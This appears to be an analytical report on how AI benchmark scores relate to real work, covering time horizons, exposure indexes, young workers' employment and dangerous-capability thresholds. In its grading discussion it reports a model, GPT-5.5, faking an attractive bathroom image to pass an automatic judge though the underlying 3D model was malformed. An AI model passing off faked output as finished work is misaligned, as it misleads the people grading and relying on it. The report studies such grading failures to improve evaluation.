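| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100% with an adapted setup, 70.3% with the standard one (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval, wins or ties against professionals | 47.6% (2025) | About 74% (later update) |
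| METR's 50% time horizon | About 2 hours 17 minutes (August 2025) | Beyond the test's reliable range of 16 hours (May 2026) |

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. The November figures are for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two FrontierMath figures come from slightly different sets of questions, because Epoch AI has revised Tier 4 since its launch. GDPval results from 2026 mostly use Elo ratings, such as the 1932 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 in June. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't measure how many tasks a model can do at a professional's level.

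To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success and $\beta$ determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

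Ho and colleagues' capability number explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for a single benchmark. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so this is evidence that general scores predict performance on technical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as operating a computer and self-driving. METR found that horizons in other domains grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

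### Do hard problems give advance warning?

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen later than those on FrontierMath Tier 4, which fits the argument that hard tests show what may come next. Tier 4 scores were at about 5 per cent in July 2025. The Remote Labor Index first passed 5 per cent in results that the Center for AI Safety published less than eight months after the test's release in October 2025, so it trailed Tier 4 by at most about eleven months at that level. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 87.8 per cent on Tier 4, and the Remote Labor Index reached 41.3 per cent in November, so the lag at the 40 per cent level was at least five months.

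GDPval contradicts the idea that scores on hard problems predict performance at ordinary work. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, a few months after the best score on Tier 4 mathematics problems was about 5 per cent. A high mathematics score would have come too late to serve as a warning about written office work.

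Ho and colleagues' equation can account for both results. If the frontier of capability rises at a rate of $r$ a year and two tests have similar slopes, the time between the frontier reaching a given score on a hard-problem test and the same score on a test of ordinary work is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{D_{\text{ordinary}} - D_{\text{hard}}}{r}$$

The lag is positive if the ordinary work is harder for AI and negative if it is easier. On this reading, GDPval is easier for AI than Tier 4, and the Remote Labor Index is harder. The lag also shrinks when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. A 0.5-unit difference in difficulty would mean a lag of about 17 months at the earlier rate and 9 months at the later one. A forecaster who estimated the lag from data before the speed-up would expect ordinary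 work to change later than it did.

None of this establishes that progress in mathematics causes or predicts progress at work. Scores on both have risen over time, as nearly every AI score has. A better test would be whether models that are unusually good at mathematics for their general capability have successors that are unusually good at ordinary work. There are too few scores on tests of paid work to try this yet.

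### Explaining the gap

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems but only about a fifth of the freelance projects. One possible reason is that models' training data included the answers to benchmark questions, or very similar ones. OpenAI was concerned that its models had been trained on old software flaws, so it tested them on a new version of ExploitBench built from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on the new version, compared with 100 per cent on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, compared with 78.5. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop.

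Memorisation is a poor explanation for Astra's mathematical ability. OpenAI reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The training data could not have contained that proof, because the best previous bound was 240.

Grading probably explains more, because answers that are easy to check, as in mathematics, are also easy to train on. METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The Center for AI Safety saw the same problem when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. In one case GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a grader could see that the 3D model was malformed only by opening it. Automatic grading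 distorts scores more than rankings, since the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

Strict marking can also make ordinary work look harder than it is. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 per cent in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92 per cent of the time would score about the same. The 33 per cent may be the more useful figure for a contract review, where one missed exclusion can be expensive, while the 92 per cent may be more useful for a first draft that someone will check anyway.

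Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 30 percentage points because of the software around the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports a pass rate of 42.6 per cent and an average score of 73.1 per cent for the same model. The two sources used different versions and scoring rules, which partly explains the difference. These gaps are larger than most differences between leading models.

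Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index also comes from better setups. In its 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. It did not measure how much each change helped. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent with this setup, so the difference between them comes mainly from the models, though Fable 5 also had three times the budget per project.

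Task length explains little of the gap. Success falls as tasks get longer on METR's software tasks and in the usage logs. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon did not fit the data. Using METR's horizon to forecast performance on freelance design would therefore assume a pattern that does not hold there.

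Missing context is harder to measure, but it may matter most for people's jobs. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work and compares its human testers to new hires, who know nothing about the project beforehand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and required the models to find the context themselves. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. One research group's tasks are a small and unusual sample of the economy, but they show that a model can lead on nearly everything that evaluators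 measure and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI

NIST's analysis of science questions gave some evidence that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, and other results show this more clearly. In March 2026, people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 83 per cent of the Tier 4 problems but scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI. It scored 0.19 out of 1 on a test of transcribing printed string quartets, which a trained music copyist can do reliably.

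The Center for AI Safety found similar cases in freelance work. The models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a professional, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Even within software, the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to whether a model can do it. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

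Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. GPT-6 Astra raised the score on the string quartets from 0.19 to 0.84. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI in business, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining unevenness is no longer mainly simple errors and has become harder to describe. This makes it risky to assume that models can already do whatever people find easy.

An evaluator who wants hard questions can choose them by how often current models fail, which is how Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty. Many of those questions could come from everyday work. A buyer can learn more about how models will perform in an accounts department next year from a badly scanned invoice that most of them misread than from an olympiad problem that all of them solve. The invoice also separates the models better.

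## Employment data

A weighting that predicts economic disruption should give high scores to occupations that later lose jobs or gain fewer than others. Researchers can check this with exposure indexes, since each is a weighted average of task scores. They rank occupations by the index, then compare employment at the top and bottom of the ranking before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

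Comparing exposed workers with others can mislead because the groups differ in many ways. Just before ChatGPT came out, the quarter of US workers with the highest exposure on Anthropic's measure earned 47 per cent more than workers with no exposure. Of the exposed group, 17.4 per cent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed. Higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom could affect these groups differently. An exposure index might then seem to predict the effects of AI when it only separates office work from manual work.

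### How observed exposure works

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published an index called observed exposure in March 2026. Theoretical exposure counts the tasks that AI could speed up. Observed exposure also asks whether people use AI for those tasks at work, and how. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the O\*NET tasks that the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues class as feasible for a language model, alone or with extra software.
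2. Keep the tasks for which Anthropic's records show enough work-related use.
3. Give a task full weight if AI does it automatically, and half weight if AI helps a person do it.
4. Average the results over all the occupation's tasks, weighting each task by its share of working time.

In simplified form, the score of occupation $o$ is

$$X_o = \sum_t h_{ot}\, u_t \left(\alpha_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha_t)\right)$$

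where $h_{ot}$ is the share of working time that task $t$ takes, $u_t$ is 1 if the task passes the first two steps and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_t$ is the automated share of its use. The table applies this to an invented insurance clerk.

| Task | Share of time | Feasible for AI | Enough use at work | Type of use | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter data from claim forms | 40% | Yes | Yes | Automation | 0.40 |
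| Write to claimants | 20% | Yes | Yes | Augmentation | 0.10 |
| Check policy terms | 15% | Yes | No | – | 0 |
| Inspect damaged property | 25% | No | – | – | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.50. If every feasible task counted in full, theoretical exposure would be 0.75.

The number of conversations matters only in the second step, and a task with a million conversations counts no more than one that just passes the threshold. Observed exposure is therefore closer to workforce weighting than its name suggests, because working time sets the weights and usage determines only which tasks count and by how much. The half weight for augmentation is an assumption, and a different value would change the scores of occupations where AI mostly assists.

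Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, with 75 per cent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers are also near the top, at 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero because their tasks appear too rarely in the records. Computing and mathematics as a whole has an observed exposure of 33 per cent, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94 per cent.

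### Projected growth, unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory first compared their index with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of each occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034. Each 10-point increase in observed exposure was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth. An occupation like programming would therefore be projected to grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure, other things being equal. Theoretical exposure alone did not correlate with the projections.

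This result weakly supports using usage data. The projections are forecasts, so it shows only that the index matches the expectations of the government's analysts, who may have been thinking about AI too. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight. They also point out that the Bureau's past projections usually got the direction right but added little to a simple extension of past trends. Other forecasts have done worse. One well-known study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, and a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy growth.

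The study used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with that among the 30 per cent who had no exposure. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT came out, and the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 per cent, but it could miss a rise of half a point. It would also miss people who took a worse job or stopped looking for one.

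There is weak evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young workers. Each month, about 2 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has been stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring into exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. There was no such decline for workers over 25. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to study.

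### How much depends on whose users supply the data

Observed exposure uses one company's records, and that company's users do not resemble the workforce. In May 2026 Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut, in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much this affects estimates of AI's effect on jobs. They start with the ratio

$$\psi_o = \frac{f_p(o)}{f(o)}$$

where $f_p(o)$ is occupation $o$'s share of the conversations on platform $p$ and $f(o)$ is its share of employment. In February 2026, computing and mathematics occupations had 32.3 per cent of Claude.ai conversations and 3.4 per cent of US employment, so their ratio was 9.5. For transport workers, with 0.2 per cent of conversations and 8.9 per cent of employment, it was about 0.02. To reweight an index to the workforce, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its ratio.

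They then ran the same regression with each of ten measures of exposure, using 13.1 million responses to the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, from 2015 to 2024. Each regression estimates how much employment changed in 2023 and 2024 for workers whose occupations were one standard deviation more exposed. The table shows seven of the ten results, in percentage points. The last column leaves out the two worst years of the pandemic.

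| Exposure measure | Change in employment | Change without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversation shares, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai conversation shares, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Claude API shares, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Microsoft Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
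| Microsoft Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

All these effects are small. A coefficient of −0.139 means that one to two fewer workers in every thousand had a job. Yin and Ogut report that the coefficients differ by a factor of 1.9. That figure matches the ratio of the largest coefficient, −0.222, to −0.116, so it seems to leave out the two reweighted measures. With those included, their appendix gives a factor of 22.4.

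Reweighting reduced the coefficient by 93 per cent for observed exposure and by 42 per cent for Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce. Yin and Ogut conclude that much of the apparent effect of AI on employment comes from which occupations use each platform.

Yin and Ogut describe the ten coefficients as uniformly negative, but they also report that consumer and enterprise data from Claude give opposite signs. Both statements are correct because they refer to different calculations in the same table. The first calculation measures exposure as each occupation's share of API records, and its coefficients for the two dates tested are −0.144 and −0.152. The second rebuilds the observed exposure index at three dates, once from Claude.ai data alone and once from API data alone. Its coefficients are −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076 with Claude.ai data, and +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055 with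 API data.

None of the three positive estimates is statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the largest runs from about −0.03 to +0.14. The rebuilt indexes also cover a much smaller sample, between 4.5 and 6.2 million responses. The API version therefore detects neither a fall nor a rise in employment. API customers use Claude for different tasks and automate more of them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who the users are, although Yin and Ogut suggest it does.

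### What reweighting does to the ranking

After reweighting, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. (Customer service representatives were already second in Anthropic's published list. The rise of 145 places that Yin and Ogut report for them starts from a ranking by Claude.ai conversation shares.)

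The new order partly reflects the size of each occupation. Dividing by $\psi_o$ is the same as multiplying by $f(o)/f_p(o)$, so a larger share of employment raises the score. If two occupations have the same exposure and the same number of conversations, but one has ten times as many workers, its reweighted score will be ten times as high, although AI can do no more of each worker's job. If the original measure consists only of conversation shares, reweighting turns it into a list of employment shares, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. Such a ranking would help a government find where many affected workers are, but it is less suitable for predicting whether a cashier is more likely to lose a job than an actuary.

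The correction may also be too strong for observed exposure. Yin and Ogut assume that an occupation's measured exposure rises in proportion to its share of conversations, but Anthropic uses conversations mainly to check whether a task passes a threshold. If programmers sent Claude half as many requests, their score would stay at 75 per cent as long as their tasks still passed the threshold. The reweighted coefficient is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.08, so the data are compatible with an effect not much smaller than the original −0.139.

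Including the pandemic years affects the results at least as much as the choice of platform. Without 2020 and 2021, the coefficient for observed exposure shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003, though the Copilot score and the latest Claude.ai shares keep most of their effect. In those years people in office jobs kept working while restaurants and shops closed, which makes exposed occupations look worse by comparison in later years. Yin and Ogut are inconsistent about trends before ChatGPT. In one passage they report that none of seven measures shows a significant difference between exposed and unexposed occupations, and in another that six of ten do.

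The link with projected growth is just as sensitive. Yin and Ogut repeated Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison with other measures, and the direction of the result changed:

| Exposure measure | Change in projected growth per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot score | −1.50 points |
| Observed exposure | −0.70 points |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.38 points |
| Share of workers who say they use AI at work | +1.67 points |
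| ChatGPT use | +1.74 points |

The ChatGPT data exist only for broad groups of occupations, and some of the survey rates are based on as few as five respondents. Still, the positive figures are a reason not to treat heavy AI use as a sign that an occupation is declining. People in growing occupations may use AI a lot because it helps them.

### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records give a more detailed picture because they cover millions of workers every month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divides occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure, using the 2023 ratings.

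They find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The difference is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would stand at 110 per cent of its starting level, but it stands at 89 per cent. The shortfall is

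$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19$$

or 19 per cent. The same calculation gave 15 per cent with data to July 2025. (The first version of the study became known for a figure of 13 per cent, but that came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so it is not comparable.)

Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The shortfall among young workers comes from reduced hiring, since separations fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Base pay has changed little with exposure, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs.

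### Automation matters more than the amount of use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks from how they use it. They put measures of automation, augmentation and overall use in one regression. Each figure below is the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on one measure, with the other two held constant.

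| Age | Automation | Augmentation | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −2.0 |

Only the first two automation figures and the +2.4 for augmentation are statistically significant. With more recent data on Claude use, the automation figure for the youngest group is −8.4, so the result does not depend on one release of the data.

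This is better evidence on weighting than the agreement with projections because it concerns actual employment. Once the regression includes automation, the amount of use adds little information about young workers' employment. A usage weight that counts every conversation equally would therefore miss the most important distinction here, between automation and augmentation. The result supports Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automation more weight. It might also justify giving augmentation less than half weight when forecasting job losses among young workers, because augmentation's estimated effect on their employment is close to zero.

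A third factor could still explain why two occupations differ in both automation and hiring. For example, firms may find standard, well-documented work easy to automate and also easy to send abroad or postpone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their labour force, and fell least in the states that use it least. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the states that use Claude most may also have different industries.

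### Education, the pandemic and the choice of firms

Differences in education between occupations may explain much of the gap in young workers' employment growth. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. In the sample followed since 2021, the difference falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer significant.

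It is hard to say which estimate is better. If the pandemic harmed the education of recent graduates, or too many people trained for the same careers, the adjusted figure is more accurate. But generative AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from books and courses, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The divergence also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, so a problem confined to graduates cannot explain all of it.

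Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was also on a different path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17, most of which came after November 2022, took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

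The payroll sample also has a larger share of large firms than the economy as a whole. For 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed fifths. The American Community Survey shows a gap of about 2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the difference between the sources may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. The 19 per cent shortfall may be about right for offices like those in the payroll data, but it should not be applied to every young American in an exposed job.

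### Five other exposure measures

A direct comparison of weightings would ask which index best separates the occupations where young people's employment fell from those where it grew. The nearest thing to this is an appendix in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat their analysis with five other measures:

- the 2018 ratings of suitability for machine learning;
- the 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans;
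- a 2023 version of that index for language models;
- a 2023 version for image generators;
- the AI applicability score from Microsoft's Copilot conversations.

On every exposure measure, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not rank the measures, and the differences are too small to suggest that one is best. A score based on usage logs did about as well as scores made without them.

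The agreement between the measures makes the main finding more robust, but it also makes these data a poor test of weightings. Bick and colleagues found in their worker survey that the 2018 ratings hardly predict which occupations use AI. Yet young people's employment fell about as much in the occupations identified by those ratings as in those identified by the other measures. An index can therefore match the employment data without identifying where people use generative AI. This may be because all the measures tend to separate desk work from manual work, and hiring of young people for desk work has slowed for several reasons.

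To learn more, researchers would have to look at occupations on which the measures disagree. *Who Uses AI?* found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the 2021 Felten index and the 2023 ratings, so there are many such occupations. But each has fewer workers than a whole fifth, so the results would be noisier.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The timing of job losses is another problem for any claim that an index tracks the effects of AI. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues estimated the risk of unemployment for each broad occupational group, using monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They divided the number of claimants from each group by the number of people employed in it.

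Workers in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than other workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and disappeared in some later quarters. The risk in the most exposed occupations then levelled off even as AI spread. Frank and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured exposure with records of what people use Claude for.

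Interest rates fit the timing better than ChatGPT's release does. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. In a model without interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed occupations rises by a large and statistically significant amount after ChatGPT. When Frank and colleagues let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the terms for the period after ChatGPT become insignificant and add almost nothing to the model's fit.

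New graduates in a set of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles showed a similar pattern. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and the gap opened before late 2022. But graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models can perform found work faster after ChatGPT's release, and those who entered highly exposed occupations earned more in their first job. If AI had simply made those skills worthless, slower job searches and lower pay would be more likely.

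Brynjolfsson and colleagues have two replies to the interest-rate explanation. First, their estimate for young workers is almost unchanged when they adjust for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates. However, their measure of that response comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on office work. Second, the shortfall kept growing after rates had stabilised and started to fall, which is harder to reconcile with the interest-rate explanation.

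Both studies may be right about the workers they cover. Someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the claims data largely miss the people firms stopped hiring. The claims data are better evidence that ChatGPT did not cause widespread layoffs among exposed workers.

### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

All of these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) also uses data on which workers and employers in Denmark used AI. Its 2024 survey has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that include accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard linked these answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs.

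One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT was released. Average earnings and hours did not change measurably, and the results rule out an effect of more than 2 per cent after two years. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said that the tools made them much more productive. Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. However, too few users changed occupation to affect the average.

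Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers had fallen in Denmark's exposed occupations, as in the United States. However, firms that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not account for the fall. Employment, hiring and departures changed similarly at these firms and at others, including among early-career workers.

This is a serious problem for the view that exposure indexes track AI replacing workers. If firms were replacing junior staff with chatbots, the fall should be larger at firms that had adopted them. But a firm without chatbots might still have cut hiring because it expected to need fewer people later, or because it lost business to a rival that used AI. A comparison between firms would not detect either effect. The data also end in December 2024, when AI could automate far less than it can now.

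The Danish results suggest that AI use is a poor proxy for displacement when weighting evaluations. A survey or log would show a great deal of AI use in these 11 occupations, even though pay and hours hardly changed. Employment may not change until AI takes over most of a job or, in an O-ring model, all of its steps.

### The case of mathematicians

Someone might want to predict outcomes other than total employment. The case for giving weight to hard problems is strongest in mathematics, where the job is to solve them.

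Mathematicians could take the steep rise in scores on research-level problems as some warning that their work may change. They would learn very little from a test weighted by ordinary ChatGPT or Claude use, since so few requests concern research mathematics.

Weighting by workforce size also gives mathematics very little weight, because official figures count only about 2,200 mathematicians. (Most academic mathematicians are counted as university teachers.) If all 2,200 lost their jobs, the loss would be smaller than a 0.1 per cent cut in customer service jobs. An evaluator can reasonably ignore an occupation this small when predicting total job losses, but not when advising doctoral students.

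A perfect AI score on a mathematics evaluation would not show that mathematicians will lose their jobs, because universities might still hire them to teach, choose problems or explain what proofs mean. If the jobs did disappear, the reason might be that computers can check proofs rather than that mathematics is difficult, but data on one occupation would not be enough to tell which.

### Would weighting by difficulty predict jobs better?

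None of the ten measures in *Who Uses AI?* or the five alternatives in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* weights tasks by how hard people find them. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a difficulty-weighted index would track employment better than one weighted by use or working time.

The Felten index comes closest, because it gives more weight to abilities that an occupation needs at a high level. But it divides by the sum of the weights, so a job that requires a high level of every ability scores no higher than one that requires a low level of each.

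Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried an index of "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and courses. The index combines the education an occupation requires with activities such as mathematics, law and data analysis. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that scored higher, but the relationship was no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates. Formal education is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long qualification can lead to routine work.

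The occupations with falling youth employment include software development and customer support. Most people would find software development much harder. Anthropic's records show heavy use of AI in both occupations, and much of that use is automated. These two cases fit automation better than difficulty as an explanation for the fall in employment, though a real test would need hundreds of occupations.

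Such a test could estimate

$$\Delta \ln E_o = a + b_1 X_o^{\text{auto}} + b_2 X_o^{\text{hard}} + \varepsilon_o$$

where $\Delta \ln E_o$ is the change in the logarithm of young workers' employment in occupation $o$, $X_o^{\text{auto}}$ is an index of automated use and $X_o^{\text{hard}}$ is an index that gives more weight to tasks people find difficult. O\*NET does not rate the difficulty of tasks, so researchers would need another source, such as how often trained workers fail at them. They could fit the equation to data up to the end of 2024 and see which index better predicts employment in 2025 and 2026. Data entry, where people find the work easy and firms automate much of it, would be more informative than programming, where both indexes would probably be high.

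## Tests of rare capabilities that could cause severe harm

An evaluator who wants to predict total job losses can ignore very small occupations. Severe harm is different, because one successful attack on a power grid can do more damage than millions of badly written emails. The expected harm from task $i$ over a year is

$$H_i = n_i\, p_i\, v_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of attempts, $p_i$ is the chance that an attempt leads to harm, and $v_i$ is the severity of that harm. For an attack, $p_i$ is the attacker's chance of success with the AI's help. For ordinary work, it is the chance that the AI makes a harmful mistake. The table applies the formula to an invented AI service with 10 billion requests a year.

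| Type of request | Requests a year | Chance of harm | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing and questions | 9.9 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $9.9 million |
| Medical and financial advice | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Help with a major cyberattack | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |

One request in ten million concerns an attack, but these requests account for 94 per cent of the expected harm. A random sample of a million requests would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, and privacy rules like Anthropic's would then remove it from the published figures.

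The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If an attack's chance of success were below about 1 in 167,000, the ordinary requests would do more harm in total. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is that low, an evaluator would need about 500,000 realistic attempts with no successes. Evaluators instead test under controlled conditions whether an AI can do the difficult parts of an attack.

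Evaluators should not average the results of these tests with scores on ordinary work. The average would rise if a model got better at spreadsheets, which would make it more useful, but also if it got better at attacks, which would make it more dangerous.

### Testing in cybersecurity, biology and AI research

Cybersecurity evaluators use short challenges, which each test one skill, and "ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps. Both developers and governments run such tests. OpenAI, for example, had the security company Irregular test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

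In biology, evaluators cannot safely test the harmful outcome itself, so they ask models expert questions about laboratory work or run "uplift" trials, which compare how well people do on harmless substitute tasks with and without an AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. This shows that a model can have rare expertise, but not that a beginner could use its answers successfully in a laboratory. Uplift trials test this more directly, though they are slow and usually have few participants.

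To test models' ability to do AI research, evaluators give them research tasks, ask a developer's staff how much AI speeds up their work, and measure how fast new models improve. Staff surveys can be weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. Research tasks have problems too, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

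### Limits instead of averages

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A framework typically sets a limit $T_k$ for each dangerous capability $k$. If $c_k$ is the model's measured level, the developer has to act when

$$c_k \ge T_k \quad \text{for any } k$$

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on cyberattack and 0.1 on both biology and AI research, and every limit is 0.5. Its average of 0.37 is under the limit, but its cyberattack score is well over, and being bad at biology doesn't make it less dangerous to computer networks. With a separate limit for each capability, evaluators also don't have to decide how many cyberattacks are as bad as one epidemic, as they would with a weighted average.

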